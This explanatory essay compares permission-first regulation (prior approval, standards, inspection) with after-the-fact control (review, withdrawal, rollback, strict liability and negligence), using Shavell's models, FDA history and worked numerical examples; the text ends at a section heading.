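# Prior approval or later liability and review: how to control risky action

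## Permission before, consequences after: the choice and its terms

A society, a firm or a private person can control a risky action by requiring permission before it begins, or by letting it go ahead and then checking it, stopping it, reversing it or making someone pay for the damage. Scholars in law and economics, the field that supplies most of the theory on this choice, call control before the action *ex ante* and control after it *ex post*. In the United States, for example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence and approved it. A homeowner whose town has no rule protecting trees, however, can cut one down without permission, and a court becomes involved only if the tree damages the neighbour's garage and the neighbour sues.

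The same division exists between whole industries. Issacharoff (2007), in *Regulating after the Fact*, compares the FDA with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The SEC makes companies disclose information in standard forms, but share offerings don't go through trials as drugs do, and enforcement starts when allegations of wrongdoing surface. Issacharoff thinks this arrangement is more typical of the United States, and that the country regulates "not entry but consequences". The arrangement relies heavily on people outside government. Issacharoff cites a study by Howell Jackson, which found that between 2000 and 2002 private class actions recovered twice as much for victims of alleged securities fraud as the SEC and the Department of Justice did.

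### The instruments in the order in which they act

Prior approval is a rule that an action may not start until someone with authority has permitted it. How strict it is depends partly on what happens if the authority does not respond. A drug company must wait for explicit approval. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission, but they may close the deal if the commission does not respond within a set period. The length of the wait also varies. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, put the average time from pre-clinical testing to FDA approval at twelve years for drugs and three to seven for medical devices, while the Boeing 737 MAX was tested for less than two years before American regulators authorised it.

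A regulatory standard is a minimum level of care that a person must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm occurs. Inspectors or police enforce it. Logue (2016), in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation*, gives the examples of workplace rules on wiring, sprinklers and exits, rules on seat belts in cars, and speed limits. Drivers don't need permission for each journey, but they break the rule if they speed, even if they hurt no one.

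Later review means any check made after an action has started or finished, such as an audit or an investigation. A review changes little unless it can lead to consequences. One is withdrawal, an order to stop an activity already under way, which regulators use sparingly. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that when new risks of a drug come to light, the FDA usually adds a warning to the label and informs the public. Sometimes it restricts use, and only rarely does the drug leave the market. Withdrawing a drug prevents further doses but does nothing for patients who have already taken it. Rollback goes further than withdrawal by restoring, as far as possible, the state of things before the action.

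Liability is a duty to pay for harm, which a court decides after the harm has happened. It has two main forms. Under strict liability, people who cause harm pay for it however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the law requires. If the homeowner hired a good crew, roped the trunk and still hit the garage, the homeowner would pay for the damage under strict liability, but the neighbour would bear the cost under negligence. Negligence is the dominant rule, according to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Under both rules, the court must establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care the injurer took and how much the injurer should have taken.

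| Instrument | When the authority looks | What triggers the look | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before the action | An application | The applicant and would-be users, if the authority wrongly refuses; third parties, if it wrongly permits |
| Regulatory standard | Before or during the activity | An inspection or a complaint | The firm, if the standard is too strict; third parties, if it is too lax |
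| Later review | After the start or the end | A schedule, a sample or a warning sign | Third parties, for harm done before the review or missed by it |
| Withdrawal | While the activity runs | Accumulating bad news | Users who lose a good product; third parties, if the order comes late |
| Rollback | After the action | Discovery that it was a mistake | Whoever pays for the reversal; third parties, for what nobody can restore |
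| Strict liability | After harm | A victim's claim | The injurer, if the court blames the wrong party; the victim, if the claim fails |
| Negligence | After harm | A victim's claim | The injurer, if the court wrongly finds carelessness; the victim, if it wrongly finds care |

### How the instruments arrived

Societies acquired these powers in roughly the reverse of the order in which they act. According to Henry and colleagues, liability was the earliest form of regulation, followed by powers to order unsafe products off the market, and then by agencies that authorise products in advance. In the United States the shift away from the courts was fairly abrupt. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, place it between 1887, when Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, and 1917. They argue that large corporations had learned to defeat lawsuits with better lawyers,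 long delays, political pressure and bribes. They cite estimates that the families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and that roughly 40 per cent received nothing. A defendant facing a rare, very large payment has a stronger reason to corrupt the court than a company facing modest, routine compliance costs has to corrupt an inspector.

American drug law went through the same stages. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded medicines but, as Meadows recounts, did not require anyone to submit anything before marketing. Henry and colleagues therefore date FDA authorisation of drugs too early when they place it in 1906. To remove a product, the government had to prove its label false and, from 1912, also had to prove intent to defraud if it was challenging a therapeutic claim. In one case, a jury found for a former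 shirt salesman who promoted Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a diabetes remedy, even though the government showed jurors the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

Congress shifted the burden of proof to drug manufacturers in 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine named Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people. Manufacturers now had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but if the FDA did not act on an application in time, it was approved automatically. Congress did not require the agency's specific approval, along with substantial evidence that the drug worked, until it amended the law in 1962, more than half a century after federal drug regulation began.

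Economists took up the comparison later still. In *Prior Regulation Versus Post Liability* (1977), Donald Wittman framed it as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Inputs are what people put into an activity, such as the speed of a car or the ropes on a tree. Outputs are the results, such as a collision or a damaged garage. Approval and standards apply to inputs, so an authority that relies on them has to examine many people who would never have hurt anyone. Liability applies to outputs, which limits the examination to cases that went wrong, provided somebody notices them.

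### Why control the action at all

A homeowner who fells a tree without help saves the cost of hiring a professional, while the neighbour bears most of the risk. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that the person engaging in it does not fully bear. Logue gives the example of a widget factory that pollutes its surroundings. Since the owner suffers only a small fraction of the damage, the factory may spend too little on cleaner equipment. It may also make too many widgets, because their price does not reflect all the harm from making them. Too little care and too much activity are separate problems, and a rule can fix one without fixing the other. Henry and colleagues model an extreme case, in which a firm earns the same profit whether its product turns out good or bad for society. Without regulation, the firm would launch the product at once and never withdraw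 it.

Private arrangements can sometimes deal with an externality without a regulator. *Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) uses the example of workplace safety, where such arrangements ought to do well because dangerous employers have to offer higher wages, unions can write precautions into contracts, and insurers can insist on them. Such bargains are much harder to strike when the people at risk are strangers, like the residents downwind of a factory, whose remaining private remedy is a lawsuit. Shleifer argues that if courts settled disputes cheaply, predictably and impartially, efficient regulation "would be an exception, not the rule".

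### When timing would make no difference

Galle (2015) observes in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* that the timing of the authority's intervention "would not matter" with perfect information, fully rational actors and complete credit or insurance markets. In this ideal case, from which the theory starts, everyone involved understands the risk and responds to it sensibly, every harm can be traced to the person who caused it, and that person can always pay.

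Suppose a falling trunk would do $20,000 of damage to the garage. Without ropes the chance of hitting it is 10 per cent, and with ropes, which cost $500, it is 1 per cent. Skipping the ropes then carries an expected cost of $2,000, while using them costs $500 plus $200 of remaining expected damage, $700 in all. The ropes are worth buying, and each instrument gets the homeowner to buy them:

- Under strict liability the homeowner compares an expected bill of $2,000 with one of $700.
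- Under negligence, with ropes as the required care, the comparison is between $2,000 and $500, since a careful homeowner owes nothing.
- A standard can simply require ropes, and a permit office can refuse anyone who does not have them.
- A charge in advance equal to the expected damage (economists call it a Pigouvian tax) again comes to $2,000 without ropes, and to $700 with them once the price of the ropes is added.

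In Shavell's general model, x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and h is the harm. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, and x\* is the level of care that does so. Under strict liability, the injurer's expected cost is also x + p(x)h, so the injurer chooses x\*. Under negligence with the legal standard set at x\*, the injurer avoids liability by spending x\* and gains nothing by spending more, so the injurer again chooses x\*. An authority that knows p and h can calculate x\* and require it beforehand.

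The match is exact for care but looser for the level of activity. If removing the tree is worth $600 to the homeowner but the full cost is $700, including $500 for ropes, the tree ought to stay. A strictly liable homeowner faces the whole $700 and leaves it standing. Under negligence, or a rule that only requires ropes, the homeowner faces just the $500 and cuts it down. A permit office could refuse the job, but it would have to know how much the homeowner valued the view.

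The rule therefore determines who needs to be fully informed. Logue points out that an authority acting after the event mostly has to measure harm, whereas one acting beforehand has to predict it. But under liability the homeowner with the saw still has to predict the harm, a task that prior approval gives to the official.

### Two ways to be wrong

An official who has to predict whether an activity will be harmful will sometimes permit a harmful one (a false approval) or block a beneficial one (a false refusal). Suppose an activity brings society a gain G if it turns out good and a loss L if it turns out bad, and the official estimates the probability of a good outcome as r. If the decision is final, it makes sense to permit the activity when rG is greater than (1 − r)L, that is, when r exceeds L/(G + L). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the official should be more than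 90 per cent sure of a good outcome before permitting the activity. With the same evidence, requiring a higher probability reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. Better evidence can reduce both, but it takes time and money to gather.

Approving a harmful drug attracts more attention than delaying or rejecting a good one. The laws of 1938 and 1962 both followed disasters with identifiable victims. The second disaster involved thalidomide, a sleeping pill associated with the birth of thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. An FDA medical officer had kept it off the American market. Patients who go without a good drug because it is late or never arrives are harder to identify. Even so, Congress responded in 1992 to long complaints about slow reviews by making drug companies pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster.

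Control after the fact can make both errors too. A harmful actor may win in court or never be taken to court. A useful one may decide not to act for fear of later penalties or reversal, and this loss of worthwhile activity is called the chilling effect. Shleifer notes that heavy damages, combined with unavoidable court errors, can push firms out of a business or stop them from entering it. There is no record of a refusal in these cases because nobody denied the firms permission.

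### Where the positions part

Most disagreement about whether to require approval beforehand or impose consequences afterward is about which part of the ideal case fails, how often and how badly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) reduced the question to differences in knowledge, inability to pay, the chance of escaping suit and administrative costs, and much of the later debate still concerns these four factors.

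Defenders of liability think that the people who run an activity usually understand it better than officials do, and that in many fields injurers are easy to find and able to pay. Defenders of prior approval point to harms that surface years later and are hard to trace to anyone, and to firms that are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. They also doubt that everyone plans for distant lawsuits, since a manager who expects to have left the company by then has little reason to fear them. People who favor using both reply that each fails only in part, so a standard can set a minimum level of care while the threat of damages encourages further precautions.

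A fourth position starts from the fact that sometimes neither the official nor the firm can learn whether an activity is harmful until it is running. This makes a trial with the option of withdrawal or rollback attractive, to a degree that depends on the undo cost, k, which is what it takes to reverse an action once taken. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) study this situation in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* and find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to review the decision later.

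## The case for letting people act and making them pay for harm

People who prefer liability to prior approval argue first that the person taking a risk often knows more about it than an official does. The homeowner can see which way the trunk leans, knows what stands under it and can get a price for ropes in an afternoon. A permit official would have to send somebody to find out. A homeowner who must pay for any damage has a reason to use this knowledge, and no official has to collect it first.

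Ropes cost $500 and cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, so they are worth buying if whatever is under the tree is worth more than about $5,600. Suppose one homeowner's tree stands over the $20,000 garage and another's over a $3,000 shed. A town that cannot tell the two apart has to make one rule for both. If it requires ropes, it wastes $230 at the shed, where $500 of rope prevents $270 of expected damage. If it doesn't, it loses $1,300 at the garage, where the same ropes prevent $1,800 of expected damage. Under strict liability, the first homeowner buys ropes and the second doesn't, which avoids both losses.

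*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) works out the general version. The harm h that a person might cause varies across the population, and each person knows their own h while the regulator knows only the distribution. Let p(x) be the probability of harm when someone spends x on care. Care is ideal when one more dollar of it prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −p′(x)h = 1, so ideal care rises with h. A regulator limited to a single standard does best to set the level that is ideal for the average harm. People who threaten less harm than average then spend too much on care, and people who threaten more spend too little. Under liability, everyone who is sure to be sued for the harm they cause and able to pay for it chooses the ideal level.

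This advantage is greater when people's circumstances differ more. If every tree in town stood over a similar garage, a uniform rule would suit nearly every case, and Shavell finds that regulation then does better if liability has any weakness. Logue accepts direct orders for the same reason where one precaution is worthwhile for nearly everybody, as with seat belts. Where the best precaution varies, an agency that orders widget factories to install a particular filter has to know the costs and effects of that filter and of every alternative, including making fewer widgets. An authority that only charges for the harm can leave those comparisons to the factories.

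Strict liability makes the fullest use of private knowledge. Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot establish this after a crash, so they cannot require it under negligence law. A strictly liable driver has a reason to check because he pays for the crash however careful he was. The argument from private knowledge is therefore weaker for negligence, the rule that courts mostly apply.

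The case for liability is weaker still where the people acting know less than the officials. Logue imagines a couple who run a small roadside hotel well but have no idea what a modern sprinkler system would be worth to their guests. In an extension of the 1983 model, Shavell splits the harm into a part that only the injurer knows and a part that only the regulator knows. An injurer who underestimates the regulator's part takes too little care, even if certain to be sued and able to pay. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that expertise alone does not justify inspections, because an agency could publish the standards it thinks right and let courts enforce them after accidents. American courts already tend to treat a breach of a safety regulation as negligence. But published standards would protect the hotel's guests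 only if the owners read them before a fire.

### Checking only after a fire

The 2012 paper's main argument is about the cost of finding out whether people took care. Inspectors visit restaurants whether or not they burn, while a court examines a restaurant only after a fire. To isolate this difference, Shavell assumes that neither inspectors nor courts make mistakes, that a check costs the same whoever carries it out, that the state pays for it, and that every restaurant can pay what it owes.

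Sprinklers cost $2,000 and reduce a restaurant's long-term risk of fire from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers reduce expected harm from $4,000 to $1,000. After subtracting their cost, the net benefit is $1,000. A legal requirement to install them is worth having if enforcing it costs less than $1,000.

Suppose inspectors check every restaurant, at a cost of $500 per check. The requirement is still worthwhile, but it would not be if a check cost more than $1,000.

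Under negligence, the owner of a restaurant without sprinklers has a 4 per cent chance of having to pay $100,000, an expected cost of $4,000, so the owner spends $2,000 on sprinklers. With sprinklers, the risk of fire is 1 per cent, and so is the chance that a court will have to examine the restaurant's conduct. If that examination costs $500, the expected cost of enforcement is $5. If it cost $100,000, the expected cost would be $1,000.

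Inspectors could save money by visiting at random. If the fine for missing sprinklers is also $100,000, a 2 per cent chance of a visit is enough, because the expected fine then equals the $2,000 price of the sprinklers. Enforcement costs fall to $10 per restaurant.

| Method | Chance of a check once sprinklers are in | Expected cost per restaurant | Highest cost of a check at which the rule is worthwhile |
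|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every restaurant | 100% | $500 | $1,000 |
| Inspect at random | 2% | $10 | $50,000 |
| Negligence | 1% | $5 | $100,000 |

Negligence remains cheaper than random inspection because a court examines a restaurant only after a fire, and the chance of that falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent when the owner installs sprinklers. The owner installs them because of the 4 per cent chance, after which the state pays for checks at only the 1 per cent rate. Random inspections have to continue at the same rate however many restaurants comply, even if sprinklers prevented every fire and left the courts with nothing to examine.

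The result holds even if fires are not rare. Suppose the risk of fire is 8 per cent without sprinklers and 5 per cent with them. If every fire led to a lawsuit, courts would examine 5 per cent of restaurants, more than the 2 per cent that inspectors examine. But the state can reduce the number of lawsuits, for instance through court fees or rules of evidence. If only a quarter of fires lead to a lawsuit, a restaurant without sprinklers faces a 2 per cent chance of being sued, which is just enough to make the owner install them. Courts then examine 1.25 per cent of restaurants.

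In general, let c be the cost of the precaution, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances of harm with and without it. With a fine equal to the harm h, inspectors must check with probability c/h. A careless restaurant faces the same threat from lawsuits if the probability of suit after a fire, q, satisfies qp₂ = c/h. Courts then examine careful restaurants with probability qp₁, which is lower than c/h because p₁ is lower than p₂.

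By the same formula, liability's cost advantage over random inspection is at most the ratio of p₂ to p₁, which is four in the original example. Random inspection is therefore cheaper if a court's inquiry costs more than four visits by an inspector, as an inquiry with lawyers and expert witnesses usually does. Shavell acknowledges that the cost of a check may differ in practice, since an accident can destroy the evidence.

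The comparison also depends on the fine. A $100,000 fine for missing sprinklers would be hard to justify when nothing has burned. With a $5,000 fine, inspectors would have to visit 40 per cent of restaurants, at an average cost of $200 per restaurant. Even if every fire went to court, an inquiry could then cost up to $20,000 before negligence liability became more expensive than inspection. As Shavell also points out, a state willing to impose fines far above the harm could inspect very rarely, provided restaurants could pay them.

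### What a court can look into

Liability review can be thorough because it happens rarely. New York City's fire code lists hundreds of precautions and tells people to keep open flames away from decorations, but it does not appear to cover paper decorations hung too near a hot halogen lamp. If the decorations caught fire and someone sued, a court would probably consider that hazard. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. A court can apply this test to any precaution, including one that no official thought of beforehand.

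Shavell argues that this division of labour between regulators and courts makes sense. If a fire code does not mention oily rags in a storage closet, officials probably never considered them, rather than deciding that removing them was not worth the trouble. Checking every closet in the city would cost more than it saved, whereas a court has to ask about a closet only if a fire starts there.

Regulators also make these savings, without private lawsuits, when they investigate after a fire or an oil spill and fine those who broke the rules. Strict liability has a similar advantage over a tax on expected harm. To set the tax, a tax office would have to find out whether each restaurant had sprinklers, whereas a court applying strict liability only has to establish the damage after a fire.

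### Entry without a permit

If actions are checked only after they cause harm, newcomers can start without permission. Issacharoff describes the United States as regulating consequences more than entry, and contrasts it with places that require permits first. A typical Russian business once needed 300 to 500 permits to open, and still needed about 70 in 2001. Issacharoff also cites a comparison of 85 countries by Simeon Djankov and colleagues, who found that countries with heavier regulation of entry had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better goods.

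This evidence is suggestive at most. Djankov and colleagues also found that countries with heavy entry rules had less democratic governments, which may explain some of the corruption. And their study covers permission to open any kind of business, so it is of little use in judging whether a company should have to test a drug before selling it. Issacharoff regards drugs as an exception because a contaminated product can do vast harm before its maker's reputation suffers.

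The case for open entry is stronger in financial markets. Rules written in advance are easy to evade when products change quickly, which is one reason the SEC has preferred to act against misconduct afterwards.

Issacharoff argues that markets should be opened only if people can be held accountable for harm afterward: "Ex post accountability is the prerequisite for ex ante liberalization". This requires that injured people can get the information to prove their case and reach a court able to enforce the result. Some American licensing rules mainly ensure that there will be money to collect. Milk dealers in New York, for example, must pay into a bond each month, which the state can use to compensate farmers if a dealer fails to pay them. By the same logic, a legislature that caps damages, or lets companies force customers into private arbitration, weakens the control that made open entry acceptable.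 Issacharoff was writing in 2007 against a wave of such proposals.

The drawback of this arrangement is an expensive and erratic court system. Issacharoff admits that people with similar injuries can receive very different awards, and says multinational companies complain that their American ventures often consume more than half of their yearly litigation budget. But when asked how easily they can bring a product to market, the same companies complain about delay, corruption and compliance costs abroad.

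### Injurers who cannot pay or never face suit

In Shavell's basic example, restaurants own enough to pay for the damage from a fire, and every fire leads to a lawsuit. Many real injurers are poorer or harder to catch. Shavell concedes that both problems weaken the threat of liability, and gives the example of a restaurant with only $10,000 in assets. Without sprinklers, its expected liability is 4 per cent of $10,000, or $400, so the owner has no financial reason to spend $2,000 on them.

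An inspector can still get the sprinklers installed. If visits are certain, any fine between $2,000 and $10,000 will work, and with the largest fine the restaurant can pay, a 20 per cent chance of a visit is enough. (Shavell's footnote uses a sprinkler cost of $3,000, which raises the chance needed to 30 per cent, but the conclusion is the same.) Poverty limits both fines and damages, but it weakens inspection less. When checks are certain, a fine has to exceed only the cost of the precaution, while damages are due only after a fire and so must be many times larger to deter as well.

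In the restaurant example, an owner installs sprinklers only if the expected payment after a fire is at least $50,000. An owner with $60,000 who was certain to be sued would install them, and so would a rich owner who expected a suit after only six fires in ten. But limited assets and a chance of escaping suit weaken the incentive more when they are combined. In Shavell's 1983 model, an injurer with assets y responds to q × min(h, y), the probability of suit times the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. An owner with $70,000 and a 70 per cent chance of being sued therefore expects to pay $49,000 after a fire, and leaves the sprinklers out.

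When care is a matter of degree, people take less of it if their assets fall at all short of the harm they could cause, or if there is any chance they won't be sued. They still take more care as the potential harm grows, but only until it equals their assets. A company worth $1 million would pay the same amount for a disaster that caused $10 million of harm as for one that caused $10 billion.

The 1983 paper treats two limits on liability as common. Even a large firm can often do more harm than it could pay for, and victims may be unable to trace an illness or a polluted river to its source. An inspector doesn't have to prove who caused the harm, only check whether a required filter is there. Shavell finds that liability alone is the best policy only when suit is certain and everyone can pay in full. Otherwise, adding a regulatory standard helps. The 2012 paper also recommends using both,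 although its calculations favour negligence liability.

### Insurance as supervision in advance

Insurance can cover harm that a small restaurant couldn't pay for itself. Logue argues that it also turns the threat of later liability into a form of supervision beforehand. If a strictly liable restaurant in Shavell's example has insurance that covers the full harm, the insurer can expect to pay out $4,000 without sprinklers and $1,000 with them, so competing insurers would quote premiums about $3,000 apart. The owner can save that $3,000 by spending $2,000 on sprinklers. An owner who knows nothing about fire risk only has to compare two quotes, which partly answers the worry about the roadside hotel.

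Economists have usually worried about the opposite effect, called moral hazard, in which people take less care when someone else will pay. Logue and Omri Ben-Shahar respond in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that once an insurer has collected the premium, it gains from every loss the customer avoids. Insurers therefore send engineers to examine landfills, review product designs and warnings, and show employers how to reorganise a workplace. Their claims departments also turn the vague duty to take reasonable care into simple rules, such as presuming that the driver behind is to blame in a rear-end collision.

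Insurers limit their checking much as courts do in Shavell's account. They accept most answers on an application form without verifying them, then look closely at the forms of customers who make a claim. Customers who lied can lose their cover.

Most of this evidence shows that insurers try to reduce risk, not that they succeed. Ben-Shahar and Logue cite some direct evidence from workers' compensation, where insurers adjust an employer's premium to its injury record and safety has improved, especially in larger firms. An insurer's visits may make a firm more careful, but still less careful than it would be if it had no insurance and enough money to pay for its own accidents.

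Logue acknowledges other limits. Some American states restrict the premiums that insurers may charge, an insurer that pays for safety research also benefits its competitors, and what is profitable for an insurer is not always best for everyone else. Above all, the restaurant with $10,000 has little reason to buy $100,000 of cover, since most of the premium would protect people other than its owner. Brian Galle, a critic of relying on later penalties, doubts that insurers could make managers care about distant costs even if firms did buy insurance.

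Logue's remedy is to require firms to carry insurance in amounts close to the real risk. He grants that this is a form of control in advance, though officials would decide only that a firm must insure, and insurers would set the price. Insurers would also have a power much like a licensing office's, because a firm that could not get insurance could not operate. American states have been reluctant to let insurers stop people from driving in this way. Most run schemes for drivers whom private insurers reject, and California requires each car insurer to take a share of them.

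Compulsory insurance does nothing about harm that nobody traces. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, so a factory whose pollution never leads to a claim will not pay a higher premium for it.

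## The case for permission first: harm that is never traced or never paid for

Liability is weakest when nobody can trace a harm to the person who caused it, or when that person cannot pay for it. The case for requiring permission first rests mainly on these two gaps, because inspections and permits depend much less on tracing the harm or on the person's ability to pay.

The two gaps, inability to pay and escape from suit, are among the four factors that Shavell identified in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. They can only count against liability. The other two factors, knowledge about the risk and running costs, often favour it, as they did with the tree and the restaurants. The remaining question is how severe the gaps must be to outweigh the other factors.

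### How a weak threat lowers care

Shavell's 1983 model, which Shavell published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* the following year, gives a way to do this. Ideal care, as before, minimises x + p(x)h. A strictly liable person minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Again, q is the probability of being sued and y is the person's assets. Someone who could do $80,000 of damage, has $60,000 in assets and has a 50% chance of being sued will take the care that would be right for $30,000 of damage.

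A standard does not depend on q or y, because in the model nobody may start the activity without meeting it. Its weakness is that one level has to fit everybody, as with the garage and the shed. The best level s minimises s + p(s)E(h), where E(h) is the average harm.

The standard is better than liability when suits are rare enough. If q is zero, nobody is sued, so nobody spends anything on care. A standard of zero would have the same result, and the regulator could have chosen it but found a higher standard better. As q rises, costs under liability fall while costs under the standard stay the same, so the ranking changes at a single value of q. The same reasoning applies to assets. The standard is also better when people are sufficiently alike, because one level of care then suits nearly all of them.

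The size of the harm affects the liable person's incentives only through min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and what that person can pay. A company with $1 billion that is certain to be sued has the right incentive to prevent a $900 million accident, so by this reasoning it needs no permit. A tree surgeon with $5,000 has too little incentive to protect a $20,000 garage. Large harms call for control in advance because they are more likely to exceed what the liable person can pay. This conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that people care only about average costs, so one catastrophe is no worse than many small accidents with the same total harm, and that every harm has a price in money.

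The model also assumes, unrealistically, that officials never misjudge the average risk, keep an applicant waiting or turn down somebody who meets the standard. It supports requiring a certain level of care, and permission is one way to enforce that requirement. Letting a licensing office refuse an activity altogether needs a further argument.

### Ninety-one kinds of injurer

Shavell illustrates the model with people who might each do harm h of between $10,000 and $100,000, with every thousand-dollar amount equally common. If a person spends x dollars on care, the chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra $10 of care cuts it by about 63 per cent. Care is ideal when another dollar of it prevents a dollar of expected harm, or 0.1e^(−0.1x)h = 1, which gives x\* = 10 ln(0.1h). That comes to $69.08 for a person who might do $10,000 of harm and $92.10 for one who might do $100,000.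 At the ideal level, each person's expected harm is $10.

Average harm is $55,000, so the best single standard is to spend 10 ln(5,500), or $86.12, on care. The person at the bottom of the range has to spend $17 more than is worthwhile, which raises the total cost of care and expected harm from $79.08 to $87.94. The person at the top spends $6 too little, which raises the total from $102.10 to $104.31. The average total is $94.62 with ideal care and $96.13 under the single standard, so holding everyone to the same standard wastes an average of $1.51 per person.

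Shavell compares the standard with strict liability for three combinations of assets and probability of suit. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of suit, liability costs an average of $94.73, clearly less than the standard. With $60,000 and 50 per cent, it costs $99.44, over $3 more than the standard. Shavell also ranks liability ahead in the middle case, with $70,000 and 65 per cent, but the formulas give a cost of $96.17, about five cents more than the standard. Raising the chance of suit by half a percentage point would make liability cheaper.

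In the middle case, liability and the standard do equally well overall. Liability works better for people who could cause less than about $33,000 in harm, because the standard makes them overspend on care. For everyone else the standard works better, because the threat of suit is too weak to produce even the average level of care.

In this example, either problem alone must be fairly serious before liability does worse than the standard. If everybody could pay in full, liability would do better until the chance of suit fell to about 60 per cent. If suit were certain, it would do better until assets fell to about $40,000, well below the average harm. When the two problems occur together, much milder ones are enough. If people did not differ, so that everyone's potential harm was $55,000, liability would do worse even with ample assets and a 90 per cent chance of suit, though only by six cents.

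Shavell also gives figures for the version of the model in which one part of the harm is known only to the regulator. That part might be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, and people act on their own uncertain estimate, which averages $10,000. If it is $20,000, the best standard rises to $87.80, but people facing liability do not adjust. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 per cent chance of suit, liability alone still does better than the standard alone, by about 14 cents a person. A regulator with better information can therefore still do worse than liability if it has to treat everyone alike.

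None of these totals includes the cost of courts or inspectors. Shavell supposes that nine disputes in ten settle for about $100 in administrative costs and the tenth goes to trial for $1,000, an average of roughly $200 per dispute. Because lawsuits are rare in the example, this adds only about five cents per person in the middle case. (Shavell's footnote uses an accident rate of 0.0003 and gives 18 cents, but 0.0003 times $200 is six cents.) The standard keeps its small lead in the middle case only if checking compliance costs less than about ten cents per person. With $60,000 and 50 per cent, it keeps its lead if checks cost up to about $3.37 each. Shavell concedes that random checks would be cheaper, but when the two approaches are nearly tied on care alone, liability is in practice the better choice.

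The exact crossing points depend on the curve that Shavell chose for p(x), in which a little care goes a very long way.

### Multiplying the damages

In theory, the standard remedy for missed lawsuits is to raise damages in the cases that are brought. If injurers are sued only half the time, courts can double the damages. More generally, if injurers are sued with probability q, courts can multiply the damages for a harm h by 1/q. The expected payment after an accident is then q · h/q = h, so a strictly liable person again takes ideal care. This is one economic reason for punitive damages, which American courts can award beyond the victim's loss.

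Multiplying damages stops working when the multiplied award exceeds the person's assets. With multiplied damages, a person minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h/q, y), which equals x + p(x) · min(h, qy), so care is ideal only for harms up to qy. In Shavell's middle case that limit is 65 per cent of $70,000, or $45,500. A person who does $30,000 of harm owes about $46,000 and can pay it. A person who does $60,000 of harm owes about $92,000 but pays only $70,000, and so takes the same care as someone who could cause $45,500 of harm.

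The limit becomes severe when suits are rare. Suppose a chemical plant does $1 million of harm and has a one in twenty chance of being held liable. The court should award $20 million. If the plant has only $4 million, its expected payment is $200,000. That is more than the $50,000 it would expect to pay without the multiplier, but only a fifth of the harm. A multiplier does nothing for harm that nobody traces, because there is no case in which to apply it.

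Courts would also need to know q, but the accidents most informative about it never come before them. If courts overestimate how often injurers escape liability, they will set damages too high and some worthwhile activity will stop.

Changing from strict liability to negligence can do more to encourage care than multiplying the damages. Shavell's model assumes strict liability, and a footnote remarks that negligence would leave the general character of the results unaltered. That is correct, but the numbers in the example change considerably. Under negligence, a person who takes the legally required care owes nothing, so saving a few dollars on care exposes that person to the whole payment. With Shavell's curve, taking ideal care is worthwhile as long as the expected payment, q · min(h, y), is at least 1/e of the harm, or about 37 per cent. This holds for everyone in the first two cases.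 With assets of $60,000 and a 50 per cent chance of being sued, it fails only for people who could cause more than about $81,500 of harm.

| Assets and probability of suit | Strict liability | Strict liability with damages multiplied by 1/q | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $94.68 | $94.62 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $95.56 | $94.62 |
| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $98.11 | $96.55 |

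*Average cost of care and expected harm per person. The single standard costs $96.13 in every case, and ideal care costs $94.62.*

The negligence column is based on the generous assumption that courts know the ideal care for each of the ninety-one kinds of injurer and can always tell whether someone took it. Even then, negligence does worse than the standard in the last row. Both repairs also fail completely as the threat of liability approaches zero. The case for control in advance is therefore much stronger for an illness that surfaces after thirty years than for an injurer who is a little short of money.

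### Which activities have these features

Shavell thinks that the law already roughly follows this pattern. Courts handle some accidents without much help from regulators, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's garage or a person running for a bus and knocking somebody over. In these cases it is clear who caused the damage, and that person or their insurer can usually pay for it.

Heavily regulated activities are different because the harm they cause may never be traced or paid for. A hotel fire, an explosion or a dam collapse can easily cause more damage than the owner can pay for. A case of lung cancer might come from the patient's workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. Some harms take decades to appear, and others are spread so thinly that no single victim would gain by suing. Sometimes a regulator needs only common knowledge, such as the danger of speeding past a school or driving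 explosives through a tunnel. In other cases, the risk is so technical that a public body may understand it better than the firm does. Nuclear accidents, asbestos and drugs with harmful side effects combine several of these features.

This sorting of examples is plausible, but it is not a test, because Shavell did not measure q or y for any of these activities. He says the fit is only "very approximate" because interest groups also shape the rules. A firm might welcome a licensing requirement because it keeps competitors out, and the resulting law could look just like one Congress passed to deal with untraceable harm.

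### Firms with less to lose than the harm they cause

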